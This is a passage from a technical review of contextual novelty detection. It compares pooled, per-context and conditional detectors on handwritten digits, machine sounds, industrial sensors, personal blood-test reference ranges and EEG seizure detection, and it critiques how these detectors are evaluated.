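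For the detector with scores from 1 to 4, a threshold of 1.5 catches every novelty but also flags every normal input from B. A threshold of 3.5 gives no false alarms but misses every novelty in A. A perfect AUC in each context therefore does not guarantee that a single threshold will work for both.

Detection and false-alarm rates at a given threshold can also mislead when pooled across contexts. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector that only recognises the context catches 90% of the novelties with an overall false-alarm rate of 10%. But it flags everything from B and nothing from A, so its false-alarm rate is 100% in B and 0% in A.

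The false-alarm rate and the detection rate in each context reveal this, provided both are measured at the threshold that the detector will use in practice. Wilkinghoff and colleagues note that builders usually set the threshold on training data and assume that it remains valid in use. A test should therefore use a threshold chosen without the test data. The false-alarm rate requires only normal data, so it can be measured even in contexts without any novelties.

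An average false-alarm rate over contexts can hide a context where the detector fails. If 19 patients have a false-alarm rate of 1% and one has a rate of 81%, the average is 5%. At one reading a minute, the 19 patients each get about 14 false alarms a day and the other gets more than 1,100. Reporting the worst context's rate reveals this, but that rate is the one most inflated by chance. If 100 contexts all have a true rate of 5% and the test has 100 independent normal inputs from each, the highest measured rate will typically be about 11%. Consecutive heartbeats or video frames are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

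### Which patients are in the training data

Researchers usually cut long medical recordings into short segments. If they assign these segments to the training and test sets at random, almost every patient ends up in both. Leave-one-patient-out testing avoids this. The researchers train on all patients but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat this for every patient.

Suppose a group's resting pulses lie between 60 and 80, except for one athlete's, which stays around 48. A simple detector scores each reading by its distance from the closest reading in the training data. If the readings are split at random, the training data include some of the athlete's, so the athlete's test readings score close to 0. If the athlete is left out of the training data, the closest training reading is 60, and the athlete's readings score about 12. Only the second test shows that a new user like the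 athlete would get constant false alarms.

Brain recordings make the problem worse because a model can identify people from them. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that interpret electrical recordings from the scalp, cites a network that picked the right person out of 40 in 62.6% of cases, against 2.5% by chance. In diagnosis, where all of a person's recordings have the same label, healthy or ill, a classifier that recognises a person from training can repeat that person's label. This shortcut does not work in seizure detection, since the same patient has both ordinary and seizure segments, but differences between patients still make seizures harder to detect in new patients.

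In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) note that many studies of brain disorders assign EEG segments to training and test sets at random, and ask whether this explains their high accuracy. According to Li and colleagues, accuracy can fall from above 95% with random splitting to about 60% on people who were not in the training data. Those figures are for classifiers trained on labelled examples of both classes, so a novelty detector could lose more or less accuracy.

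A detector that will be used on new patients should be tested on patients left out of the training data. A detector that learns each patient's own baseline needs earlier data from that patient, so a fair test trains on the patient's earlier recordings and tests on later ones. Splitting segments at random would inflate the score, because a segment from 10:01 in the training data is almost a copy of the segment from 10:02 in the test data.

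### Manufactured anomalies

Most public datasets have no labelled contextual anomalies, so researchers make their own. The standard method comes from Song and colleagues' 2007 paper on conditional anomaly detection. Researchers pick a random record, draw a sample of other records, and find the one whose behavioural values differ most from those of the first. They then create an anomaly by combining the first record's context with the other record's behavioural values.

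Kuo and colleagues, in *Detecting Outliers in Data with Correlated Measures* (2018), object that many such swaps probably produce normal data. Suppose the context is the time of day, and resting pulses average 70 beats per minute, with a standard deviation of 10, in both the morning and the evening. For a morning reading of 70, the most distant of 50 other readings will typically be about 25 beats away, at 45 or 95. That is 2.5 standard deviations from the average, which is unusual but below a threshold of 3, and it is as normal in the morning as it was in the evening.

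A detector can also find many swapped values without knowing the context. In *Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied a version of the method for networks such as social networks, where a person's context is the people they are connected to. It replaces the person's attributes with those of the most distant of 50 candidates. That candidate tends to have large values, so measuring the length of the attribute vector gave an AUC of nearly 0.98 on four datasets. This is close to what a short calculation predicts. If the chosen candidate has the longest vector of the 50, another random record would have a longer one with probability 1/51, so the AUC would be 50/51, or about 0.98.

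Li and van Leeuwen (2023), in *Explainable Contextual Anomaly Detection using Quantile Regression Forests*, add that swapping within clean data cannot produce values more extreme than those already there. Their own method has these steps:

1. Rescale every behavioural attribute so that its values run from 0 to 1.
2. Pick some records at random and leave their contextual attributes unchanged.
3. Add a random number to each of their behavioural attributes, either between 0.1 and 0.5 or between −0.5 and −0.1.
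4. Put the changed records in place of the originals, even if some values now fall below 0 or above 1.

Li and van Leeuwen consider the changed records very unlikely to remain normal in their context. Whether that is true depends on how widely normal values vary within the context, because the size of the change is relative to the whole dataset. If the wrist monitor's readings run from 40 to 190, the changes are between 15 and 75 beats per minute. With the averages and standard deviations used earlier (70 and 10 at rest, 150 and 12 on a run), about one in seven changed readings stays within two standard deviations of its own context's average.

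Another one in seven falls within two standard deviations of the other context's average, and only these test for masking. The remaining five in seven fall outside both ranges, so a good pooled detector could find them. A small gap between a pooled and a conditional detector on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the gap stays small when novelties look like another context's normal data.

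The method also changes every behavioural attribute independently, while a real fault may affect only one or change several together. Li and van Leeuwen calculated the behavioural values in their ten artificial datasets from the context and added only a little noise, which makes context more informative than it often is in practice.

How researchers use the method also matters. Bindini and colleagues applied it to five public datasets, changing between 2.4% and 9.7% of the records before splitting the data. Changed records could therefore end up in the training data, which a detector is supposed to treat as normal. The researchers also tested their detector on real measurements of the aorta from 1,110 normal subjects and 351 patients with a malformed heart valve.

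Another alternative to manufactured anomalies is to have people judge real cases. Kuo and colleagues had three experienced taxi riders judge each of 6,517 New York taxi trips and took the majority verdict. Their detector caught 89% of the outliers among these trips. But they had chosen roughly equal numbers of trips from four groups: those that only their detector flagged, those that only a rival flagged, those that both flagged and those that neither flagged. The last group contained about 90% of all trips, and 6% of the trips judged from it were outliers. After weighting each group by its true size, they estimated that their detector caught 55% of all outliers.

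## Do separate models beat a pooled one, and can one model told the context match them?

Rushe and Mac Namee (2020) tested both questions directly in *Deep Context-Aware Novelty Detection* by training per-context, pooled and conditional versions of the same neural network. They calculated the AUC separately in each context, which avoids the distortions of ranking examples from different contexts together. The separate models beat the pooled one by a wide margin on handwritten digits and by a smaller one on recordings of factory machines. The conditional model, a single network given the context, came close to the separate models on both.

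All the detectors were autoencoders that scored inputs by reconstruction error. Rushe and Mac Namee used the same number of layers and units, batch size and learning rate throughout. For each network, they kept the weights from the training round with the lowest error on held-out normal data. This method doesn't require examples of novelties, but it may put the pooled network at a disadvantage, because You and colleagues found that a pooled network's AUC can drop while its error is still falling.

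### How the network receives the context

The conditional network receives the context as a vector h. The simplest choice is a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position that stands for the context. Each layer k turns h into a scale γ and a shift β for every one of its units:

γₖ = h Wγₖ + bγₖ and βₖ = h Wβₖ + bβₖ.

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b along with the network's other weights. If zₖ holds the layer's values, the network replaces them with

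z′ₖ = γₖ ⊙ zₖ + βₖ,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. It then sets any negative values to zero.

This method is called FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) developed it in *FiLM* for answering questions about pictures, where the question sets the scales and shifts in the network that processes the picture. They point out that the more common method, appending the context to a layer's input, amounts to shifting the features without scaling them.

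In the earlier example with two measurements, scaling an autoencoder's outputs differently in each context lets it catch a novelty that a pooled detector would miss. Context A's normal points are (t, 0) and context B's are (0, t). Suppose the autoencoder compresses each point into the single number x₁ + x₂, copies that number to both outputs, and scales the outputs by (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. In A, it reconstructs (5, 0) perfectly but turns (0, 5), a normal point in B, into (5, 0), an error of about 7.1.

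Here the network has to use the context, because a one-number code cannot reproduce both axes without it. With a two-number code, the network could ignore the context, set every scale to 1 and copy every point with zero training error. Rushe and Mac Namee's training data always pair an input with its correct context, so nothing penalises the network for reconstructing B's normal points in context A. A conditional autoencoder may therefore work only if the network is small enough for the context to help it reconstruct the input.

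Rushe and Mac Namee also tried a learned vector, or embedding, in place of the one-hot code. They trained a separate classifier to recognise which context a normal input came from. A context's embedding is the average of the values in the classifier's second-to-last layer over all of that context's training data.

The average depends only on the context label, so a novel input can't change it. Using the classifier's values for the input under test would be simpler, but a novel input may produce a vector that doesn't represent its context. If the digits 0, 1 and 2 are normal and a 3 appears, the classifier will probably recognise it as a member of the context where 3 is normal, and the autoencoder will reconstruct it well. With this simpler method, the score would depend on x alone, so the limits on pooled detectors would apply to it too.

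The embedding changes how the network learns about one context from another's data, but it doesn't let the network represent anything new, since a one-hot code already gives every context its own scales and shifts. A plain gradient step on W for context c changes the scales of another context c′ in proportion to h_c · h_c′. This product is 0 for two different one-hot codes, so those contexts share only the vectors b. It is larger for two machines with similar embeddings, so the network learns each machine's scales partly from the other's recordings.

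### Handwritten digits

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. Rushe and Mac Namee made three contexts, each with three normal digits and one novel digit, and trained every network from ten random starting points. The table shows the average AUCs. The last column shows results for an embedding of 256 numbers, the best of the four sizes on this test.

| Normal digits | Novel digit | Per-context | Pooled | One-hot | Embedding |
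|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 0.945 | 0.609 | 0.921 | 0.926 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 0.944 | 0.491 | 0.916 | 0.830 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 0.935 | 0.518 | 0.893 | 0.874 |
| Mean | | 0.941 | 0.539 | 0.910 | 0.877 |

The pooled network performs close to chance, while the one-hot network recovers 92% of the difference between the pooled and separate models. The test is deliberately extreme, because every novel digit is normal in another context and the pooled network has therefore trained on it.

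Even so, a detector without the context could in theory do much better than 0.539. To succeed in all three contexts, it would have to score a 3 above a 0, a 6 above a 3, and a 0 above a 6. At most two of these orderings can hold at once. The other six comparisons between a novel and a normal digit don't conflict, so the average AUC can reach 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector could reach this limit by scoring 3, 6 and 0 above all the other digits, but nothing in the pooled normal data singles them out. The one-hot network's average of 0.910 is above the limit, so it must be using the context.

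### Factory machines

The second test uses MIMII, a public collection of machine sounds (Purohit, Tanabe and colleagues, 2019, *MIMII Dataset*). It contains 10-second clips of valves, pumps, fans and slide rails, 26,092 of them normal and 6,065 anomalous. The faults include leaks, contamination, unbalanced fans and damaged rails. The researchers mixed in background noise from real factories at three levels, with the machine's sound about four times as powerful as the noise, equally powerful, or a quarter as powerful.

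Rushe and Mac Namee used 16 machines, four of each type, and treated each one as a context. Their networks reconstruct snippets of about a fifth of a second, and a clip's novelty score is the average error over its snippets. The embedding has 64 numbers. Each AUC in the table averages results over the three noise levels and three random starting points. The means in the last row weight every machine equally.

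| Machine | Per-context | Pooled | One-hot | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan 00 | 0.663 | 0.614 | 0.647 | 0.649 |
| Fan 02 | 0.850 | 0.747 | 0.845 | 0.850 |
| Fan 04 | 0.748 | 0.714 | 0.764 | 0.776 |
| Fan 06 | 0.930 | 0.773 | 0.904 | 0.938 |
| Pump 00 | 0.609 | 0.466 | 0.626 | 0.600 |
| Pump 02 | 0.519 | 0.426 | 0.430 | 0.409 |
| Pump 04 | 0.950 | 0.737 | 0.938 | 0.951 |
| Pump 06 | 0.805 | 0.647 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
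| Slider 00 | 0.973 | 0.968 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| Slider 02 | 0.860 | 0.796 | 0.847 | 0.865 |
| Slider 04 | 0.765 | 0.755 | 0.840 | 0.863 |
| Slider 06 | 0.625 | 0.668 | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| Valve 00 | 0.540 | 0.362 | 0.507 | 0.479 |
| Valve 02 | 0.619 | 0.647 | 0.635 | 0.653 |
| Valve 04 | 0.625 | 0.504 | 0.594 | 0.582 |
| Valve 06 | 0.651 | 0.565 | 0.590 | 0.607 |
| Mean | 0.733 | 0.649 | 0.721 | 0.727 |

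Pooling lowers performance by 0.084 on average, about a fifth of the drop on the digits. There is less masking here because a leaking pump rarely sounds exactly like another machine in good order. The average drop is 0.15 for pumps, about 0.09 each for valves and fans, and only 0.01 for slide rails. The pooled detector does better than the separate model on two machines, slider 06 and valve 02.

The embedding network beats the separate model on seven machines, ties on one and loses on eight. If the 16 machines are treated as a random sample, its average deficit of 0.006 has a standard error of about 0.012, so the two are indistinguishable on average. The pooled detector's deficit is more than four standard errors. Single machines can still differ widely, and the embedding network scores 0.098 higher than the separate model on slider 04 and 0.110 lower on pump 02.

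Purohit and colleagues also trained small separate autoencoders, whose AUCs average 0.728 on the same 16 machines, almost the same as Rushe and Mac Namee's 0.733. But the two studies' AUCs for pump 00 and valve 00 differ by about 0.08. The pooled detector's advantages on slider 06 (0.043) and valve 02 (0.028) are smaller than that, so they may not be real.

The best embedding size depended on the test. On the machines, the mean AUC was 0.726 with 32 numbers, 0.727 with 64, 0.717 with 128 and 0.692 with 256, whereas 256 was best on the digits. Rushe and Mac Namee suspect that the larger classifier overfitted. The classifiers for all four sizes recognised machines with 82.5% to 83.1% accuracy, so this accuracy is a weak guide to the best size. A builder without labelled novelties can't choose the size by AUC, so the one-hot network's 0.721 may be a fairer estimate of what to expect.

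The absolute AUCs may also be slightly too high. Rushe and Mac Namee explain in *CANDE*, the study's public code, that the normal clips used to decide when to stop training were also part of the test. There were a tenth as many of these clips as training clips. Going by the clip counts in MIMII, they would make up about 15% of the normal test clips for fan 00 but about 90% for pump 06. All the versions used the same clips, so this should affect comparisons between versions less than the absolute values.

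The pooled network has as many units as each separate network but has to represent 16 machines, so part of its worse performance may come from a lack of capacity. The conditional networks make up most of the difference with the same number of units, which suggests that the missing context matters more. However, they are slightly larger, because the scale and shift add 34 weights per unit with 16 one-hot contexts. A larger pooled network would have separated the two explanations, but the study doesn't include one. It also doesn't test whether the results hold for networks much larger than these small, fully connected ones.

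Every machine in the test also appeared in training. A one-hot code has no position for a seventeenth machine. A builder could calculate an embedding from the new machine's normal recordings, but the autoencoder would not have trained with it. Rushe and Mac Namee left new contexts to future work. The conditional network also needs the machine's identity as input, and *How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) notes that this is not always available in a factory.

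### Training with the wrong machine's label

Kapka (2020), in *ID-Conditioned Auto-Encoder for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tried to make the network use the context. The autoencoder scales and shifts the code based on the machine's ID. In training, it receives the correct ID three-quarters of the time and has to reconstruct the sound. The rest of the time, it receives the ID of another machine of the same type and has to output a fixed vector C, whose entries are all 5. If a faulty machine sounds like a healthy machine with a different ID, the network should output something close to C, which gives a high error. In the two-axis example, this training would penalise a network that copies every point, whatever the size of its code.

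Kapka tested the method on part of MIMII and on two toy machines, using one network per machine type. The table gives the AUC without the ID, with the ID, and with the ID after adding three more machines of each type to the training data.

| Machine type | Without ID | With ID | With ID and more machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.887 |
| Toy conveyor | 0.712 | 0.703 | 0.683 |
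| Fan | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.796 |
| Pump | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.833 |
| Slide rail | 0.863 | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Valve | 0.695 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Average | 0.751 | 0.769 | 0.807 |

The ID raised the average AUC by only 0.018 and lowered it for three of the six types. The gain was larger at low false-alarm rates. When Kapka counted only the part of the curve with false-alarm rates up to 10%, the ID raised the average from 0.608 to 0.664. Adding data from more machines helped more than adding the ID, even though the new machines weren't in the test. Separate models can't benefit from other machines' data in this way.

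The data came from Task 2 of the 2020 DCASE challenge, a public competition that drew 117 submissions from 40 teams. The organisers, Koizumi, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2020), describe their baseline in *Description and Discussion on DCASE2020 Challenge Task2*. It used a separate autoencoder for each machine and would have ranked 33rd among the teams. They argue that the roughly 1,000 training clips per machine may be too few for a large network, so sharing data between machines was important. Some of the best teams trained a network to identify the machine and treated a poor match as a sign of a fault. Teams that gave an autoencoder the machine's ID came second and fifth, and the second-placed team used wrong IDs in the same way as Kapka.

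These methods have difficulty with machines that sound alike, and Koizumi and colleagues suspect that this is why several of the classification teams did badly on the toy conveyors. Kapka's method has the same problem. Suppose two machines sound identical and the training minimises the squared error. For a normal sound x, the label is right three-quarters of the time, so the best output is 0.75x + 0.25C, and the network reconstructs even healthy sounds badly. With the absolute error, which Kapka used in the experiment above, the best output is still x, but the wrong labels don't help the network separate the two machines.

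Removing the ID from training also hurts detectors that rely on classification. *Serial-OE* (2025) reports that both of its models performed worse without IDs on all six machine types in the competition's data. The networks learned to tell 41 individual machines apart when trained with IDs, but only the six types when trained without them.

### Newer comparisons on machines and sensors

Studies of industrial sensors have mostly compared separate models with a pooled one, without testing a single model told the context. Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a simulated chemical plant with 52 sensor and control variables. The plant makes products G and H in proportions of 50/50, 90/10 or 10/90, and each mix counts as a context. Islam and Carden trained one autoencoder on all three mixes and another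 of the same size on each mix, then tested them on 28 kinds of fault.

The pooled detector had an AUC of 0.681, and the separate detectors averaged 0.722. But Islam and Carden drew one curve for the pooled detector across all the mixes and a curve for each separate detector within its own mix. Part of the 0.041 difference may therefore come from ranking all the mixes together rather than from worse detection within each mix.

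They also switched the plant from one mix to another without updating the monitoring system. The separate detectors caught every change, while the pooled detector's detection rate fell as low as 22% (two of nine runs) for some changes. The pooled detector missed these changes because its training data included the new mix, a problem called masking. However, the test doesn't penalise alarms about legitimate changes. If a manager changed the schedule and nobody updated the monitor, the separate detectors would also sound the alarm. In practice, the separate detectors' advantage depends on a reliable record of what the plant is supposed to be making.

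*Cluster-Aware Causal Mixer for Online Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) also reports that training a separate model for each server or spacecraft channel gave better results than training one model for all. It attributes this to large differences between the servers and between the channels.

Milasheuski, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *On the Tradeoffs of On-Device Generative Models in Federated Predictive Maintenance Systems*, a study of five industrial sites that keep their sensor data private. In federated learning, each site trains on its own data and sends only the network's weights to a server, which combines them into a shared model. For detectors based on generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, sharing the whole model worked better than training at each site alone. These detectors were less robust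 than the other two kinds in the study, so sharing may have helped partly by making up for unstable training. Each site also set its own threshold, which removes one disadvantage of a shared model.

A newer kind of conditional detector receives the context as an example of normal behaviour rather than as a label. The detector in *Anlu* (Lan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large network pretrained on artificial sensor data and then frozen. A small added part takes a recording of normal operation from the same process as input, and the detector scores new data against that recording. For a new machine, the builder supplies a new recording without retraining anything.

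Lan and colleagues found that merely providing the recording isn't enough, for much the same reason that an autoencoder with a large code can ignore its context. If the artificial faults in the training data look odd in any context, the network can learn to recognise them without the recording. So they also trained it on pairs in which the same data appear with two different recordings. In one recording a pulse occurs in every cycle, so a missing pulse is a fault. In the other, pulses are sometimes missing, so the same gap is normal. If a detector ignores the recording, it must give the gap the same fault probability p both times, and its average training loss there is

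−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p) ≥ log 2,

with equality at p = ½. Any lower loss requires using the recording.

In each of ten collections, totalling 532 series, *Anlu* outscored eight detectors that were fitted separately to each series. The score was the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against the detection rate, with some tolerance for early or late alarms. The fitted detectors were of other types and had no pretraining, so the result doesn't show that one conditional model beats separate copies of itself. TimeRCD, a pretrained model that receives no recording, also beat all eight in seven of the ten collections.

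A test on 350 series better isolates the effect of the context. The frozen network scored 0.542 on its own and 0.607 with the added part and the recording. When Lan and colleagues replaced the recording with zeros, the score fell to 0.499, below that of the frozen network alone. The real recording gave a better score than zeros on 248 of the series. The network had learned to rely on the recording, so the rise from 0.542 is a better measure of the gain from knowing the context than the rise from 0.499.

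## Does each patient need their own baseline?

A laboratory that measures someone's blood sugar compares the result with a reference interval, the range that covers the middle 95% of results from healthy people. *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* (Coskun, 2024) describes the usual way to set this range, which is to take one sample from each of at least 120 healthy people. The range is therefore a detector that pools data across contexts, where each person is a separate context.

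In a healthy person, the level of a substance fluctuates around a set point, and set points differ between people. A result inside the population's range can therefore be abnormal for the person it came from, and one outside the range can be normal for them.

### The index of individuality

Laboratory scientists describe the two kinds of spread as percentages. The within-person variation, CV_I, is the standard deviation of one person's results around their set point. The between-person variation, CV_G, is the standard deviation of the set points across people. The index of individuality is their ratio:

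index = CV_I / CV_G.

A low index means that differences between people are large compared with how much each person fluctuates. *The Future of Tumor Markers* (2025) uses an index below 0.6 to indicate marked individuality. A veterinary review, *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* (2020), gives a second cut-off of 1.4, above which individuality is low. Veterinary laboratories now invert the ratio, so a high number means high individuality and the cut-offs become 1.67 and 0.7. They also add measurement error, CV_A, to the within-individual variation, which becomes √(CV_I² + CV_A²).

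*Evaluation of Biological Variation of Different Clinical Laboratory Analytes* reports variation within and between healthy adults in Bangladesh. Blood sugar varies by 5.10% within a person and 10.70% between people, so the index is 0.48. The study's figures also give 0.35 for sodium, 0.29 for chloride and 0.27 for phosphate.

Suppose that blood sugar set points average 5.0 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 0.54, and that a typical person's results vary around their own set point with a standard deviation of about 5%, or 0.26 at the average. Single results from the whole population then have a standard deviation of √(0.54² + 0.26²), or about 0.60, so the 95% population range runs from 3.8 to 6.2. Someone with a set point of 4.3 has a personal range of about 3.9 to 4.7. If their result rises to 5.5, it is more than five of their own standard deviations above their set point but still within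 the population range. For someone with a healthy set point of 6.0, about three in ten normal results fall above the population range.

The personal range is index/√(1 + index²) times as wide as the population range. If an illness raises people's results by three within-person standard deviations, a personal range centred on the true set point catches 85% of these cases. The population range catches far fewer when the index is low.

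| Index | Width of personal range, relative to population range | Cases the population range catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 (blood sugar) | 43% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 51% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 71% | 56% |
| 1.4 | 81% | 68% |

The advantage of a personal range shrinks gradually, with no abrupt change at 0.6 or 1.4. At 0.6 the personal range is about half as wide as the population's, and at 1.4 the advantage is smaller but still there.

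### How laboratories build a personal range

Few healthy people have enough blood tests on record to show how much they fluctuate. *Prediction interval* gives a way round this with invented data. A person has four glucose readings that average 4.21 mmol/L. The within-person variation comes from published studies, which put it at 5.0%, so the standard deviation s is 0.21. With n readings, the personal range is

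mean ± 1.96 · s · √(1 + 1/n),

which gives 3.75 to 4.67. The factor √(1 + 1/n) allows for the uncertainty in the average of so few readings. The centre of this range is personal, but its width assumes that the person fluctuates as much as other people do.

A doctor with only two results from a patient can use the reference change value. *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood* (2026) describes it as a test of whether the results differ by more than normal fluctuation and measurement error can explain. The standard deviation of the difference between two results is √2 times that of a single result. Using the figures from Bangladesh and assuming no measurement error, the limit for blood sugar is 1.96 × √2 × 5.1%, or about 14%. A rise from 4.3 to 5.0 is about 16%, so it exceeds the limit even though both results are well inside the population range.

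*A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals* (2025) tests personal ranges on repeated samples from healthy adults. The method uses population data to stabilize each person's estimate, so it can work with only a few results per person. For nine substances, the personal ranges were consistently narrower than the population ranges. A 95% range should flag about 5% of healthy results, but the population ranges flagged too many in some cases and too few in others.

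| Substance | Flagged by population range | Flagged by personal range |
|---|---|---|
| Albumin | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Phosphate | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Cortisone | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| 17-hydroxyprogesterone | 0.0% | 5.5% |

The personal range's 5.5% in the last row is close to the intended rate. A population range that never flags a healthy person is probably too wide to detect a moderate change. For albumin, the personal range flags far less than 5%, so it could be narrower still. Everyone in the test was healthy, so these figures measure only false alarms, not how many illnesses the narrower ranges would catch.

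### Set points that carry a risk of their own

A complete blood count is a routine test that measures the numbers and properties of blood cells. Foy, Higgins and colleagues retrospectively analyzed its set points in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to the hospital group Mass General Brigham's summary of the work, *Personalized Blood Count Could Lead to Early Intervention for Common Diseases*, a healthy person's set points are stable and distinguishable from those of 98% of other healthy adults.

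A blood count can be this distinctive even if no single measurement is. If each measurement separated a person from half of all other adults, six independent ones would separate them from 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98.4%. Blood measurements are partly correlated, so it would take more than six to reach that figure. The 98% describes how well set points tell people apart, not how many illnesses a personal range would detect.

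The researchers also found that set points sort people into groups whose risk of several diseases differs by a factor of two to four, about as well as common screening factors do. They suggest that personal set points could help doctors find diabetes, heart disease and kidney failure early in people who seem healthy.

This result is also a reason not to rely on a personal baseline alone. If the set point itself predicts disease, a detector that measures only departures from it discards that information. Coskun notes that doctors diagnose diabetes from a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL (about 7.0 mmol/L) or higher, and that such decision limits come from data on patients. A detector that used only personal baselines would miss diabetes in someone whose fasting glucose has been 7.5 mmol/L for years.

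A detector for contextual anomalies normally ignores how rare the context is. But when the context is a patient's own set point, it can be a symptom, so its rarity matters. A personal baseline detects change well if the person was healthy when the laboratory recorded it, but a fixed limit is still necessary for someone who has been ill all along.

### Seizure detectors on familiar and unfamiliar patients

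Seizures are visible in an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. A patient-specific model trains on recordings of the patient it will monitor, while a patient-independent model trains on other patients' recordings and has to work on a new patient.

Neither exactly matches the detectors in the earlier sections. Most seizure models are classifiers trained on recordings where experts have marked the seizures, so they learn what both seizures and normal activity look like. If such a model fails on a new patient, the patient's seizures may be unusual rather than their normal activity. The results therefore support the case for a personal baseline only indirectly. A patient-independent model also has no data from the test patient, whereas a pooled detector has trained on every context. The drop in performance on new patients therefore combines the effects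 of not knowing the context and never having trained on it.

Most studies use CHB-MIT, a public collection of recordings from Boston Children's Hospital. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-branch fusion graph neural network based on multi-head attention*, trained the same network both ways on this collection. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CPRSCA-ResNet*, did the same with another network on CHB-MIT and on recordings from two Chinese hospitals, one set from 11 children and the other from six patients aged 6 to 55. The table gives the average accuracy.

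| Study | Recordings | Patient-specific | Patient-independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yang and colleagues | CHB-MIT | 99.3% | 89.5% |
| Ye and colleagues | CHB-MIT | 99.1% | 78.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | 11 children | 96.9% | 87.2% |
| Ye and colleagues | Six patients | 98.8% | 89.2% |

The patient-specific figures are probably too high, because Ye and colleagues split each patient's data at random. Li, Yang and colleagues cut the recordings into three-second windows that overlap by half, which can inflate scores in the same way unless the split keeps neighbouring windows apart. They also used five normal windows for each seizure window in the patient-specific test but equal numbers in the other test. Averaging the detection rate and the share of normal windows classified correctly removes the effect of these different ratios and narrows the gap between the tests slightly, from 9.9 to about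 9.3 percentage points.

Accuracy also varied widely between unfamiliar patients, from 61% to 100% in the study by Li, Yang and colleagues. For four patients the model raised no false alarms but missed 26% to 42% of the seizure windows. A lower threshold might have caught more of them, which suggests that part of the loss in accuracy comes from using one threshold for all patients.

### A foundation model at chance level

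A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data so that it can be adapted to many tasks. *Multimodal Pretraining for Generalizable EEG Representation Learning* (Bakhtiarvand, Kalita and Atyabi, 2026) pretrains one on EEG recordings without seizure labels, then adjusts 7.5% of its 17 million parameters using labelled seizures from CHB-MIT.

The evaluation left out each of 19 patients in turn and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of seizure windows the model flagged and the share of normal windows it left unflagged. The model averaged 0.558, where chance is 0.5. It scored below 0.5 on nine patients, and its best score was 0.817. On patient chb17, it flagged 93.5% of the seizure windows but also every normal one.

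The usual test for this collection always uses patients chb22 and chb23, and the same kind of model scored 0.781 on it. These two patients may be easier than most. The network of Li, Yang and colleagues correctly classified 98.7% and 97.6% of their windows without training on them, compared with 89.5% for the average patient.

Bakhtiarvand and colleagues also tried adapting the model to individual patients, using the first five. Without any of their data, the model's average balanced accuracy on those patients was 0.469. Fine-tuning on 60% of a patient's data raised it to 0.643, but 5% to 40% gave only 0.490 to 0.506, which is still chance. A new patient rarely arrives with as much labelled data as the 60% condition used, and 0.643 would still be poor for a detector. The gain from adaptation might be different for the other 14 patients, who were easier for the model and averaged about 0.58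 in the original test.

### Why another study reports 97.5%

Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Attention-Enhanced Dual-Branch ConvNeXt-BiLSTM Network for Subject-Independent EEG Seizure Detection*, also left out one CHB-MIT patient at a time. Their model's accuracy averaged 97.5% and was 93.5% for the worst patient. One part of the network processes the raw signal, and the other processes an image of how the signal's frequencies change over time.

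The choice of patients explains little of the gap. Chowdhury and Hossain used 14 patients with compatible electrode channels, and nine of them also appear in the test by Bakhtiarvand and colleagues. On those nine, the average balanced accuracy is 0.97 in one study and 0.58 in the other.

The mix of test windows has a large effect on precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Chowdhury and Hossain's reported precision of 96% implies that about a third of their test windows contained seizures. In the full CHB-MIT collection, seizures take up 3 hours and 15 minutes of 983 hours, or 0.3%. At that share, with the same detection rate of 97.0% and false-alarm rate of 2.2%, precision would fall to about 13%. The model would also flag some 32 normal windows an hour, although neighbouring ones would merge into fewer alarms. The mix does not directly affect balanced accuracy, so it can't account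 for the gap unless the normal windows in the test were unusually easy.

The training procedures differ more. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues kept most of their network frozen and used 15-second windows without overlap. Chowdhury and Hossain used five-second windows that overlap by half and started from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

Another possible explanation is the choice of validation data, which are used to make decisions during training. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues used one patient to decide when to stop training and a different one for the test. The model averaged 0.729 on the validation patients but only 0.558 on the test patients, so a score on data used to guide training can be far too optimistic. Chowdhury and Hossain trained on 13 patients and tested on the remaining one, which left no separate patient for validation, yet they show a validation curve. If the validation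 windows came from the test patient and influenced the training, the score would be too high, but this problem doesn't arise if they came from the training patients.

It isn't clear from the published details which of these differences matters most. Four studies that tested seizure detectors on new patients from the same collection reached balanced accuracies of about 0.56, 0.79, 0.89 and 0.97, so neither the lowest nor the highest is a safe estimate of how well such detectors transfer. Chowdhury and Hossain say their model is not ready for use, and they call for tests on other collections and measurements of false alarms per hour.

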